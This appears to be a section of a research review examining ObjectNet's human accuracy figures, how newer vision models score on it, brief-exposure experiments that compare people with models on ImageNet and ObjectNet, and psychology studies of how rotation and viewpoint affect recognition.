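ObjectNet has no training images, and its licence forbids tuning a model on its pictures. Barbu and colleagues made one exception to test whether the models only needed some training on this kind of photograph. They kept ResNet-152's features fixed and retrained its last layer, which turns those features into class names.

| ObjectNet images per class used for training | Top-1 accuracy, classes shared with ImageNet (%) | Top-1 accuracy, all 313 classes (%) |
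|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | – |
| 8 | 39 | 23 |
| 16 | 45 | 28 |
| 64 | 50 | 31 |

They considered these gains small because training on eight images per class had raised accuracy by an average of about 37 points across 11 other datasets. They therefore concluded that the difficulty comes from the controls rather than some superficial property of the photographs.

That comparison is not quite fair, because the gains on the other datasets seem to be measured from a model that had seen a single image per class, whereas ResNet-152 had already been trained on the shared ObjectNet classes and so had less to learn. MIT CSAIL describes the improvement as slight, but going from 29% to 50% recovers about half of the drop. The test shows that training a new last layer does not recover the whole drop, but it cannot show whether adapting the model's features as well would recover the rest.

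### The 95% human score

Barbu and colleagues report in one sentence of their discussion that human performance was around 95% in preliminary results from seven annotators, who were asked which objects were present in a scene. The images that people consistently got wrong showed either an unusual example of the class or an object from an uninformative viewpoint.

The paper leaves out most of what a reader would need to compare this score with a model's:

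- It does not give the number of images. With 100 images, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points either way, and with 1,000 it would be a little over 1 point. It is also unclear whether the images came from all 313 classes or only from the 113 that the models were tested on.
- The annotators seem to have answered in their own words, but the paper doesn't explain how many objects they could name or how anyone matched their words to the classes. "Towel" might or might not count as correct for the class "dishrag or hand towel".
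- The same people did not do the same task on ImageNet, so there is no human accuracy drop to report.
- The models had to produce the one label in the dataset, with one guess or five. Nothing indicates that the annotators were scored in either way.

The paper also doesn't mention how long the annotators could look at each image. It raises the possibility that people would do no better than the models if they had little time.

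Anyone who scores free answers has to decide which class each one belongs to. When Kisel and colleagues tested vision-language models on ImageNet, they assigned any answer outside the class list to the nearest class on it. Scorers of human answers likewise have to decide whether "sneaker" counts as "running shoe". The 95% figure for ObjectNet understates how much people recognised if the scorers were strict, and may overstate it if they accepted any plausible name.

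Despite these gaps, the figure supports the conclusion that most ObjectNet images contain enough information to identify what the photographer was asked to show, because people who could look at the whole picture recognised most of the objects. The models of 2019 evidently failed to use much of that information.

ResNet-152's accuracy fell from roughly 70% on ImageNet's versions of the shared classes to 29% on ObjectNet, a loss of about 1.1 on the probit scale. If people were equally sensitive to the shift, a person who would score 98% on the ImageNet images would score about 83% on ObjectNet. Even in a very small study, sampling error would not explain the gap between 83% and the human score of 95%, though lenient scoring might.

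The 95% figure does not show that people lose no accuracy on ObjectNet, because the seven annotators' accuracy on ImageNet is unknown. If they would have scored 96% there, their drop was 1 point, but if they would have scored 99%, it was 4 points and they made five times as many errors on ObjectNet. The trained labelers who worked with Shankar and colleagues scored between 97% and 99% on ImageNet's object classes, but they had studied those classes, used a guide and received credit for any correct label. Subtracting 95% from their scores would therefore compare different people doing different tasks.

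### How later writers repeat the figure

In a Q&A published with the paper, Barbu and colleagues said that models which do very well on ImageNet "fail miserably on ObjectNet. Humans, on the other hand don't." They gave no figure there and didn't warn that the human results were preliminary.

The computer scientist Ali Borji was more careful. *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), the first version of a reanalysis, attributed the 95% to a pilot study. The published version, *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021), no longer mentions a pilot, which weakens the caveat about the strength of the evidence. In both versions, Borji warns that listing the objects in a scene is a different task from recognising one isolated object, and recommends measuring human performance on ObjectNet properly.

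### Which object did the photographer mean?

Borji mainly criticised the models' scores. An ObjectNet photograph of a spatula may also show a stove, a pan and a towel, and nothing in the image indicates that the label is "spatula". Allowing five guesses does not fully solve this, because all five may name other things in the picture. No one had listed all the correct labels for ObjectNet, so Borji could not use multi-label accuracy either.

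Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images of the shared classes and gave six models only the contents of the box. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

The boxes raised accuracy by only 10 to 15 points over the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published. Borji's own scores on whole photographs were lower than theirs, possibly because they had averaged each model's answers over several altered copies of an image. Their code was not available, so Borji ran both the whole photographs and the boxes through the same new code. The gain of 20 to 30 points in that comparison is therefore the fairer estimate of the boxes' effect, and 10 to 15 points is a cautious estimate of how much of the published drop they remove.

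The models that Borji ran on the boxes still scored well below their ImageNet accuracy. Nobody had run the best of the original models on the boxes, but Borji extrapolated that even if boxes added 30 points to the best published results, ObjectNet accuracy would still be at least 15 points below ImageNet accuracy.

Cropping shows the model which object to name, but some of the gain comes from removing clutter and making the object larger. These models shrink every picture to a small square, so an object that fills a tenth of an uncropped photograph loses much of its detail. Borji also trained and tested one network on ordinary scenes from another dataset, MS COCO, and it scored 66.9% on whole images and 78% on cropped ones. Cropping would probably have raised the ImageNet scores too, so a fair measure of the remaining drop would crop both ImageNet and ObjectNet.

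Barbu and colleagues, who made ObjectNet, also disagree with Borji about how cluttered the photographs are. They describe the objects as centred and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered. Borji considers the images more cluttered than ImageNet's, but acknowledged in 2020 that this was an impression rather than a count.

### Did people face the same ambiguity?

The wording of the human task suggests that annotators did not have to choose a single object. Someone asked which objects are present can say "stove, pan, spatula, towel" and be correct without knowing which one the photographer had in mind, while a model with one guess has to choose. If the annotators listed several objects, the closest published model score is top-5 accuracy, which was only 50% to 55% for the best models of 2019. So the ambiguity probably does not explain the whole gap between people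 and those models, though an unlimited list is still an advantage over five guesses.

Such a difference in scoring had a large effect in recent work on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues compared models' guesses with the boxes that annotators had drawn on 16,666 images containing several classes. GPT-5.4 named the object with the largest box 51% of the time, but 77% of its guesses matched one of the boxed objects. For SigLIP 2, the figures were 57% and 87%. The difference may be smaller on ObjectNet, because its photographers tried to centre the assigned object, so its position is a clue to which object to name. Many ImageNet pictures lack that clue.

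Borji also proposed a task that would remove the ambiguity about which object to name. People and models would both get the whole scene, with a box around the object to name, so they could still use the surroundings. If they got only the contents of the box, people would lose the context that helps them infer that a blurred shape beside a sink is probably a sponge.

While drawing the boxes, Borji found that many objects could be recognised only after careful examination and that some were extremely difficult. Examples included shovels and socks half hidden by the hands holding them, a printer in dim light and a pet food container identifiable only by its printed label. Several groups of classes were easy to confuse, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags. Images that ResNet-152 misclassified with high confidence also tended to look hard to a person.

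These observations come from one person, who picked out striking examples and did not count them. They do not necessarily contradict the 95% figure, because 5% of 50,000 images is 2,500, enough to include many puzzling ones. But they make it unlikely that people recognise every object at a glance.

### What newer models score

Models have improved greatly on ObjectNet, but their scores depend on how the test is set up. Most recent image models trained on captioned pictures can classify images without training on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a study of how such models withstand deliberate attacks, describes the usual method. The experimenter writes "This is a photo of a" before each class name, and the model picks the sentence that best fits the image.

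*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports 88.0% on ObjectNet for Google's largest SigLIP 2 model. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2% for Meta's model and notes that the usual ObjectNet test covers only the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. The same model scored 79.0% on all 313 classes. *DINOv3* used the other common method, which adds a simple classifier trained on ImageNet to the model.

| Model | Method | ImageNet top-1 (%) | ObjectNet top-1, 113 shared classes (%) | ObjectNet top-1, all 313 classes (%) |
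|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | zero-shot | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | zero-shot | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| InternVL-C | zero-shot | 83.2 | 80.6 | 67.2 |
| CLIP (L/14) | zero-shot | 75.5 | 69.9 | – |
| Perception Encoder | classifier trained on ImageNet | 89.3 | 80.2 | – |
| DINOv3 | classifier trained on ImageNet | 88.4 | 79.0 | – |
| SigLIP 2 | classifier trained on ImageNet | 89.1 | 78.6 | – |
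| DINOv2 | classifier trained on ImageNet | 87.3 | 66.4 | – |

The models in the first two rows are more accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the shift may still lower their accuracy, because the two tests have different classes. On ImageNet the models must choose among 1,000 names, including well over a hundred breeds of dog, whereas the short ObjectNet test involves 113 kinds of household object. Measuring the accuracy drop would require their scores on ImageNet images of those 113 classes, with the same list of possible answers. Barbu and colleagues compared their models on the same classes, but most later papers report the ObjectNet score alongside the score for all of ImageNet.

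A model's accuracy also depends on whether it is tested zero-shot or with a classifier trained on ImageNet. With the trained classifier, Perception Encoder's accuracy was 4 points higher on ImageNet than in the zero-shot test, but 8 points lower on ObjectNet. The same happened with SigLIP 2. One explanation is that the classifier learned patterns in ImageNet's photographs and labels that do not hold in ObjectNet. Another is that it had learned 1,000 classes, so it may have had more wrong answers available than a model choosing among 113 names. The published scores are not enough to separate these two effects.

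The classifiers trained on ImageNet are the most comparable to the models of 2019. The best three now lose 9 to 10 points of accuracy on ObjectNet, compared with 40 to 45 in 2019, when the gap did not appear to be closing. Unlike on ImageNet-V2, higher starting accuracy on ImageNet does not explain most of this improvement. The loss on the probit scale was about 1.1 for ResNet-152, 0.7 for DINOv2, and 0.4 for DINOv3 and Perception Encoder. DINOv3 gained only about 1 point over DINOv2 on ImageNet but nearly 13 on ObjectNet.

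Researchers also still use ObjectNet to compare ways of choosing training data. *InfCLIP* (2026) reports accuracies of about 10% to 18% on it, but these come from models trained on selected parts of a dataset and don't show what the best models can do.

### Is 95% still a meaningful ceiling?

The best zero-shot scores of 2025 are 7 points below 95% on the shared classes and 16 points below it on all 313. If the annotators saw images from every class, the 16-point gap is the relevant one. But neither gap measures how far models are behind people, because the models had one guess and a fixed list of names, while the annotators apparently had no list and were not limited to one guess. Newer models may have passed the 2025 scores.

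The 95% figure is even less useful for comparing robustness. Suppose again that the annotators would have scored 98% on ImageNet images of the same classes. With the same probit loss as DINOv3 and Perception Encoder, 0.4, they would have scored 95% on ObjectNet, which matches the reported human result. If they would have scored 99% on ImageNet, the same loss would predict about 97% on ObjectNet, so the reported 95% would make them appear less robust than the models. In 2019 the figure, though uncertain, was high enough to set people apart from every model tested. Whether people are more robust than the best models of 2025 depends on the annotators' ImageNet score, which nobody measured.

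The 95% figure is an average over seven people, not an upper limit on accuracy. Some of them, or a group allowed to confer, might do better. A model could also exceed it by learning which object a photographer usually puts in the centre. But if Volkov and colleagues' estimate of ObjectNet's label errors held for the whole dataset, wrong labels would limit even a perfect observer to about 96%.

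## How does human accuracy change when an image is shown only briefly?

Barbu and colleagues had wondered whether people with little time to look would do any better than the models on ObjectNet. Several members of the same MIT group later tested this in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023). They briefly showed images from ImageNet and ObjectNet to 2,647 crowd workers and analysed 200,382 answers to 4,771 images. Some accounts give smaller totals because an earlier workshop version of the paper had only 133,588 answers.

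### The experiment

The team chose 50 classes of household object that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, such as bananas, hammers and umbrellas, and avoided classes that are easy to confuse. For each class they took all 50 images in the ImageNet validation set and 50 from ObjectNet. They cropped every image to a square around the object because nobody can search a picture during a short flash. The cropping also removed most of the clutter that Borji had blamed for part of the models' errors.

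In each trial, a cross appeared for half a second, followed by the image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds. A mask then covered the same spot for half a second. The mask was a scrambled copy of the image, with the same mix of coarse and fine detail but no recognisable shapes. The worker then had to choose one of 50 class names, listed in random order, with no time limit. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. People usually need about 250 milliseconds to move their eyes to a new point, so only the 10-second exposure allowed a second look.

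Each session had 50 images, one per class and half from each dataset. Seven people saw each image at each duration, giving 42 answers per image. Workers held a credit card against the screen to calibrate image size and took a blind-spot test to estimate their distance from the screen. The team discarded 229 of the original 5,000 images because the label or crop was wrong, the object was unrecognisable, or a worker had seen the image twice.

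Some home monitors display an image meant to last 17 milliseconds for nearly twice as long. The team therefore repeated the test in a laboratory with 12 people, 200 of the images and a fast monitor whose timing they checked with a high-speed camera. At the middle durations, the results did not differ significantly from the online ones. The online test overestimated accuracy at 17 milliseconds, when the people in the laboratory were only about half as accurate as the online workers. It underestimated accuracy at 10 seconds, when the people in the laboratory were nearly 100% accurate, about 10 points better than the online workers, probably because they had fewer distractions.

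### From seven answers to a minimum viewing time

An image counts as recognised at a given duration if more than half of its viewers chose the right name, which means at least four of the seven. Its minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which it is recognised, provided that it is also recognised at every longer duration. Suppose a picture of a spatula gets these results:

| | 17 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 10 s |
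|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

This image's minimum viewing time is 150 milliseconds. Mayo and colleagues also give each image a difficulty score, which is the number of wrong answers out of 42. This image scores 19.

With only seven viewers, luck can affect the result. If 60% of all possible viewers would recognise the spatula at 100 milliseconds, the chance that fewer than four out of seven will is 29%. An image may also pass at 50 milliseconds, fail at 100 and pass again at 150, and it then has no minimum viewing time under the definition. This may be why the published breakdown of model accuracy covers only about 3,300 of the 4,771 images. The models did about as well on the remaining images, so those are not just the hardest ones.

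### How much longer people need on ObjectNet

Mayo and colleagues published average human accuracy at each duration only as graphs. However, the percentages in their model results show how many images have each minimum viewing time, and therefore how many a majority of viewers could name at each duration. The last row reaches 100% because the table leaves out images without a minimum viewing time.

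| Viewing time | ImageNet images with this minimum (%) | ObjectNet images with this minimum (%) | ImageNet images recognised by then (%) | ObjectNet images recognised by then (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 9.5 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| 50 ms | 43.2 | 36.4 | 52.7 | 43.7 |
| 100 ms | 15.9 | 18.1 | 68.6 | 61.8 |
| 150 ms | 11.2 | 11.3 | 79.8 | 73.1 |
| 250 ms | 5.5 | 5.4 | 85.3 | 78.5 |
| 10 s | 14.7 | 21.5 | 100 | 100 |

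The team describes the two datasets as remarkably similar in difficulty and reports that people show no gap between them. Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Growing ObjectNet*, had already concluded that ObjectNet is "not significantly harder for humans". The table supports only a weaker claim, because people's accuracy was 7 to 9 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet at display times from 50 to 250 milliseconds. The share of images that needed more than 250 milliseconds was 6.8 points higher in ObjectNet, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. People needed 250 milliseconds to recognise nearly as many ObjectNet images as they had recognised ImageNet images in 150 milliseconds.

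With 10 seconds per image, people in the laboratory were close to perfect on the two datasets together, so they can have lost very little accuracy on ObjectNet. The human drop seems to depend on viewing time, since it is noticeable after a brief glimpse and almost disappears with longer viewing. The trained labelers showed a slight sign of the same pattern on ImageNet-V2, where they kept their accuracy but labelled fewer images quickly.

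The choice of images may have made the measured drop smaller. The team used every ImageNet image of the 50 classes, but only those ObjectNet images in which the object was centred and clear after cropping. This probably made ObjectNet easier for people. However, they later discarded more images from ImageNet (144) than from ObjectNet (85), which could have made the ImageNet sample easier too.

The reported absence of a gap in human accuracy between ImageNet and ObjectNet is also partly a result of the method. The team compared people's scores on the two datasets separately for easy and hard images, as defined by minimum viewing time. An image from either dataset gets a minimum viewing time of 250 milliseconds, for example, only if most viewers recognised it at both 250 milliseconds and 10 seconds, so human scores within that group are bound to be similar for the two datasets. This selection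 also helps keep human accuracy high on the hardest images, because it excludes any image that most people could not name in 10 seconds. The laboratory results are better evidence, since those 12 people did not help sort the images. But if the sample was typical, only about 25 of their 200 images would have belonged to the hardest group, and only three people saw each image for 10 seconds.

### Which images the models miss

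Mayo and colleagues tested dozens of models on the same cropped images. The table shows the percentage accuracy of seven of these models, first on ImageNet and then on ObjectNet. CLIP models learn to match images with captions. The SWSL model learned partly from photographs outside ImageNet.

| Model | All images | Minimum viewing time 50 ms | Minimum viewing time 250 ms | Minimum viewing time 10 s |
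|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.4 → 48.8 | 91.8 → 65.1 | 61.3 → 25.3 | 49.0 → 20.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.1 → 60.0 | 95.5 → 79.7 | 79.6 → 44.8 | 64.7 → 27.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 90.3 → 64.5 | 96.4 → 83.8 | 78.5 → 46.0 | 72.7 → 30.7 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 95.1 → 82.3 | 98.1 → 94.5 | 87.1 → 62.1 | 85.5 → 57.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 71.6 → 56.8 | 84.4 → 73.5 | 55.9 → 34.5 | 34.5 → 27.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.0 → 63.3 | 90.8 → 80.5 | 67.7 → 43.7 | 48.6 → 33.6 |
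| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 px) | 92.0 → 86.9 | 96.9 → 94.2 | 89.2 → 80.5 | 73.9 → 70.1 |

Every model was less accurate on images that people needed longer to recognise. For most models, the accuracy drop between the datasets was also larger on these images. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by 16 points on images that people recognised in 50 milliseconds, and by 38 points on images that took them more than 250 milliseconds.

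Larger models were more accurate on the hard images, but their drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet was no smaller on those images. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the drop on 50-millisecond images fell from 27 points to 13, while the drop on the hardest images grew from 28 to 42. Gordon (2023), in *Image recognition accuracy*, a news article from MIT, summarises the findings by saying that larger models improved considerably on simple images and less on challenging ones. That is true of the two networks' ObjectNet scores, which rose by 19 points on the 50-millisecond images and 10 on the hardest. On ImageNet, scores rose by only 5 points on the 50-millisecond images and by 24 on the hardest, partly because the easy images left little room for improvement.

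A likely reason the gains on hard ImageNet images did not carry over is that all the models except CLIP had extra training on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes. According to the paper's appendix, these pictures came from the training set and the validation set, and every ImageNet image in the experiment also came from the validation set. If the models were trained on the test images, their ImageNet scores are too high and their accuracy drops too large. But they cannot have memorised the pictures very well, because ResNet-50 still misclassified 35% of the hardest ImageNet images.

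### Why CLIP stood out

CLIP was the only model family in which larger models consistently lost less accuracy on both easy and hard images. On the hardest images, accuracy dropped by 15 points for ViT-B/32 and by about 4 points for the largest model. The margin of error on the 4-point drop is about 7 points because there were so few hard images, so the true drop could be zero or as much as 11 points.

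Mayo and colleagues write that the reasons for CLIP's smaller drop in accuracy are unknown. CLIP learned from captions, from a different collection of images, and without the extra ImageNet training, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. A comparison between the two versions of ResNet-50 suggests that the missing ImageNet training matters. They scored 27.0% and 27.5% on the hardest ObjectNet images, so the CLIP version had a much smaller drop only because it scored 30 points lower on the hardest ImageNet images.

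This explanation can't apply to the largest CLIP model. It was about as accurate as ResNet-152 on the hardest ImageNet images (73.9% versus 72.7%), but it scored 70.1% on the hardest ObjectNet images, where ResNet-152 scored 30.7%. That 39-point advantage on ObjectNet reflects real accuracy on unfamiliar pictures.

### Do benchmarks contain too few hard images?

According to Mayo and colleagues, nearly 90% of measured performance comes from images that are easy for people. The table gives a similar result for ResNet-50 if "easy" means recognised within 250 milliseconds, with such images accounting for 89% of its correct answers on ImageNet and 90% on ObjectNet. A preliminary test on 340 images from MS COCO also found that most were easy.

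The team suspects that the usual way of building datasets removes hard images, because a picture is kept only if several annotators quickly agree on it. ObjectNet's makers tried to avoid this by keeping pictures that were hard to recognise. The team still found ObjectNet mostly easy, but this evidence is weaker because they selected clear, centred objects for the experiment.

Whether a test set has too few hard images depends on the test's purpose. Nobody has measured how often people see hard views in daily life, so a mostly easy test set might represent ordinary use well. The team's case for more hard images is strongest for uses where mistakes can cause serious harm, such as medicine and driving.

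Comparisons of average accuracy depend on the mix of images. If half of the ObjectNet images were from the hardest group, ResNet-50's accuracy would be about 48% instead of 60%, and the largest CLIP model's would be 81% instead of 87%, so the difference between them would grow by about 6 points. People in the laboratory, who were nearly perfect when given 10 seconds, would score about the same on both mixes.

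The mix of easy and hard images also explains a small part of the models' drop between the datasets. If ObjectNet had ImageNet's mix, ResNet-50 would score about 64% on it, 4 points higher than it did, which leaves 23 points of its 27-point drop unexplained. The 4 points are probably an underestimate, because sorting images by seven noisy answers has the same weakness as matching them on ten. But even with a correction twice as large, most of ResNet-50's drop would remain, on images that people find about equally hard. On ImageNet-V2, by contrast, Engstrom and colleagues traced about two-thirds of the drop to selection frequency.

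### Could a long viewing time reflect a bad label?

A wrong label should rarely produce a long minimum viewing time. If a picture labelled "vase" shows a water bottle, most people will choose "water bottle" however long they look, so the image will have no minimum viewing time. But its difficulty score will be close to 42. The team's graph of dataset difficulty uses these scores, so any mislabelled images that escaped their checks would appear there as very hard.

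Ambiguous names may also make an image seem hard. A viewer may see at once that an object is a small container but need a second look at the lid to tell whether it is a pill bottle or a salt shaker. For such an image, the viewing time measures how long it takes to find a distinguishing detail. Hesitation between two names should not by itself make an image seem hard, because workers had unlimited time to answer after every flash.

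The near-perfect laboratory scores mean that bad labels cannot be very common among the easy images, which make up most of the sample. The scores are weaker evidence about the roughly 25 hardest images. If a fifth of those had doubtful labels, only five of the 200 images would be affected.

Evidence from another dataset suggests that ambiguity is part of the explanation. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) examined the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and found that people responded more slowly to images whose labels annotators disagreed about (a correlation of 0.57). The paper also tested models whose processing time varied by image. On the 3,565 images that every annotator had labelled the same way, this processing time still predicted people's reaction time, though weakly (a correlation of 0.21). Some clear images therefore seem to need more processing than others.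 However, the study measured how quickly people responded, not how long they needed to see the image.

Mayo and colleagues describe hard images as those that require seconds of viewing, but they tested no durations between 250 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Many of the images labelled "10 seconds" may therefore need only half a second, enough for one eye movement. Others may need longer. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) found that recognition of "minimal images", fragments that are only just recognisable, can take seconds to develop.

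### What makes an image slow to recognise?

The hard images often seem to have poor lighting, partly hidden objects or unusual examples of the class, but the team found no clear trend when they compared minimum viewing times with ImageNet-X, a set of human annotations of 16 properties of ImageNet images. For example, annotators had noted pose for 21% of the images that people recognised in 17 milliseconds and for 23% of those in the hardest group.

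Measurements taken from a ResNet-50 did somewhat better. When people recognised an image slowly, the network tended to learn it later in training and to reach its final answer in a later layer. Smaller alterations to the image were also enough to change a correct answer. *Growing ObjectNet* had said that such measurements predict viewing time "with high accuracy". In the 2023 paper, the three measurements together sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times correctly in 47.7% of cases. The paper describes this as above chance, which is true if the three groups were equally large, but in the full data, always answering "short" would be right about 48% of the time.

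*L-WISE* (2024) later compared these predictors with a simpler one, the score that a network gives to the correct class before it chooses an answer. The comparison used people's mistakes in naming ImageNet animals, with 16 possible answers. The score predicted those mistakes much better when it came from a network trained to resist deliberate alterations to images. In the thesis *Characterizing Image Recognition Difficulty in Artificial and Biological Visual Processing*, Cummings (2024) used brain imaging to look for signs of image difficulty, but the analysis was preliminary. Other studies have approached difficulty without timing people. For instance, *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) generated artificial pictures at set levels of difficulty and used them to make model testing faster.

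### Which viewing time is a fair comparison?

Most of the models in the experiment process an image in a single pass from the first layer to the last. The human brain also sends signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. According to *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024), physiological evidence suggests that a mask blocks these returning signals but lets the forward pass continue. People still recognise masked images far more often than they would by chance, so showing an image briefly and then masking it seems a reasonable way to compare people with single-pass networks.

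*The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) disputes how short the flash would have to be. It estimates that feedback signals dominate perception unless the image is shown for less than about 20 milliseconds. The estimate comes from a tilt illusion, so it may not apply to photographs of objects. If it does, only the 17-millisecond condition resembled a single pass, and home monitors displayed that condition least reliably.

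A brief flash reduces the light reaching the eye as well as limiting the brain's computation, while the network receives a clean image. A network's single pass also may not be equivalent to one fixed moment of human vision. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) found that when a model needed more layers to solve a shape-matching problem, people also took longer to answer it correctly. A deep network may therefore do in one pass some of what people do with extra time.

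Viewing time may not matter much for easy pictures. In an online test with about seven possible answers, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) found that accuracy after 100 milliseconds was about 92% of accuracy after 2 seconds. With harder material, viewing time can change whether models outperform people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions, mostly with two possible answers, about images from ten benchmarks. Accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. Of the 20 vision-language models in the study, 13 were more accurate than people given the brief view, and 6 were more accurate than people with unlimited time.

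Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and not limiting viewing time, because this is closest to how models are tested and people agree with each other most under these conditions. They suggest using brief exposures to diagnose what kinds of mistakes a model makes. The mistakes of CLIP and similar models overlapped most with those of people who saw the image only briefly, but the overlap was about what their accuracy alone would predict.

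Measuring an accuracy drop in people requires the same viewing time on both datasets, but which time to choose is less obvious. ResNet-50 was right on 87% of the ImageNet images, slightly more than a majority of seven people could name in 250 milliseconds. On ObjectNet it was right on 60%, slightly fewer than a majority could name in 100 milliseconds, so no single viewing time would match people's accuracy to this model's on both datasets. The largest CLIP model scored 92% on ImageNet and 87% on ObjectNet, more than people managed in 250 milliseconds on either, so one somewhat longer exposure might match it on both. These comparisons are approximate because they compare one model with a majority of people, which is usually more accurate than a single viewer.

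## How do rotation and viewpoint affect human recognition?

Mayo and colleagues found no clear link between pose and the time people needed to recognise an ImageNet photograph. But photographs from the web mostly show objects at ordinary angles, so this does not mean that orientation has no effect on recognition. Psychologists have tested this more directly by showing people the same object at different angles and measuring how quickly or accurately they name it.

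An object can rotate in the picture plane or in depth. Rotation in the picture plane, such as turning a photograph of a bicycle upside down, changes the object's tilt but keeps the same parts visible. Rotation in depth hides some surfaces, reveals others and changes the outline. When a bicycle is photographed from directly behind, for example, little of it is visible except a wheel, a saddle and the handlebars. ObjectNet's photographers used both kinds of rotation together, so we cannot tell from their pictures how much each one impairs recognition.

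### Naming tilted drawings

Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, measured how long people take to name drawings of familiar things rotated in the picture plane. In the first experiment, 16 students named 36 watercolour drawings. They saw each drawing six times, once per block of trials, either upright or rotated clockwise by 60, 120, 180, 240 or 300 degrees. The drawing stayed on the screen until a microphone picked up the answer. In the second experiment, 12 other students named 72 black-and-white outline drawings in three blocks.

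When people saw a drawing for the first time, they took longer to name it the further it was turned from upright, and the increase was roughly linear. A watercolour turned by 120 degrees took 102 milliseconds longer to name than an upright one, or about 0.85 milliseconds per degree. For outline drawings, which took about 1.2 seconds to name on average, the difference was 280 milliseconds, or about 2.3 per degree. Colour may have helped because it stays the same at any angle. People named upside-down outline drawings faster than expected from this trend, perhaps because some objects, such as a television, look much the same either way up.

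Tilt barely affected accuracy. Error rates ranged from 3.0% to 5.0% in the first experiment and from 2.5% to 3.9% in the second, and did not vary regularly with the angle. However, these averages cover all the blocks, so most of the answers came from people who had already seen the same drawing at another angle.

With practice, tilt slowed people's naming much less. Jolicoeur gave 36 students five blocks with one set of drawings and then a sixth block with a new set. Tilt slowed them as much on the new drawings as it had at the start, so they had learned something about those particular drawings and not a general skill of reading tilted pictures. A study that shows the same object at several angles will therefore tend to underestimate how much orientation matters at first sight. Everyday familiarity with an object did not reduce the effect of tilt. People took longer to name less familiar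 objects at every angle, but tilt added no more time for these than for familiar ones.

Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson (1998) concluded that naming a tilted object does not involve mental rotation, although Jolicoeur had earlier suspected that people mentally turn a new drawing upright before they name it. In the fourth experiment of his earlier study, 12 students judged whether tilted objects would face left or right if they were upright, a task that many psychologists believe requires mental rotation. Between 0 and 120 degrees, response times rose as steeply as they had for naming, but different processes can take the same time. The 1998 study found that real or illusory turning motion affected the left-right judgements but not naming.

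### Standard views and end-on views

People also agree on which views of an object they prefer. Palmer, Rosch and Chase called these views "canonical" in 1981. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) describes the 1981 experiments. Participants rated photographs of familiar objects taken from 12 directions, described the view they had in mind when they imagined each object, and took their own photographs. They favoured similar views in all three tasks, typically three-quarter views that show several surfaces. In a fourth task, people named objects faster the closer the photograph was to the preferred view.

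Blanz and colleagues had 64 people turn computer models freely, rather than choose from a fixed set of photographs, and pick the best view for a brochure. For cars, chairs and cows, the main choices centred on views 35 to 42 degrees from the front and 8 to 15 degrees above the horizontal, although some people preferred chairs straight from the front. Objects are not necessarily easy to recognise from the views people like, but Nonose, Niimi and Yokosawa (2016), in *On the three-quarter view advantage of familiar object recognition*, found that recognition was also best at around 30 degrees.

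A three-quarter view hides few important parts and changes little if the viewer moves slightly. It may also be the view people see most often, or the one most relevant to using the object. Experience cannot be the whole explanation, because in a 1992 experiment by Edelman and Bülthoff, cited by Blanz and colleagues, people saw all views of unfamiliar objects equally often during training and still recognised some views better than others.

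Objects are especially hard to recognize when viewed along their long axis. This view foreshortens them, so a pencil seen end-on looks like a small disc. Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur (2000), in *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, compared foreshortening with tilt by having 72 students name line drawings of 72 objects. Each student saw each object once, in one of nine views. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, calculated from the published error rates.

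| Tilt in the picture plane | 20° from end-on (%) | 10° from end-on (%) | End-on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 83.3 | 80.9 | 61.1 |
| Quarter turn | 80.4 | 73.3 | 50.2 |
| Upside down | 74.1 | 71.2 | 51.0 |

Turning an upright object the last 20 degrees to an end-on view lowered accuracy by 22 points, while turning it upside down lowered accuracy by 9. Doing both lowered accuracy by 32 points, about the sum of the two. The drawings stayed on the screen until the students answered, so people can lose substantial accuracy even without a time limit on viewing. But the students were trying to answer quickly, and they got 17% wrong even in the easiest condition. Line drawings also lack the shading and texture that help people see the shape of a real object.

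Hidden parts explain only some of the difficulty. Humphrey and Jolicoeur (1993), in *An Examination of the Effects of Axis Foreshortening*, found that end-on views were harder even when the drawings kept the important parts visible. A chequered background that gave depth cues reduced the disadvantage but did not remove it. This suggests that people also have trouble judging an object's proportions when its long axis points towards them.

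People seem to compensate for tilt and foreshortening at different stages. In another experiment by Lawson and colleagues, students classified a tone as high or low and then named a picture. Tilt slowed naming less when the picture came 50 milliseconds after the tone than when it came 800 milliseconds after, but an end-on view slowed naming at least as much at the shorter delay. A likely explanation is that people can start compensating for tilt while they are still busy with the tone, but can compensate for foreshortening only afterwards.

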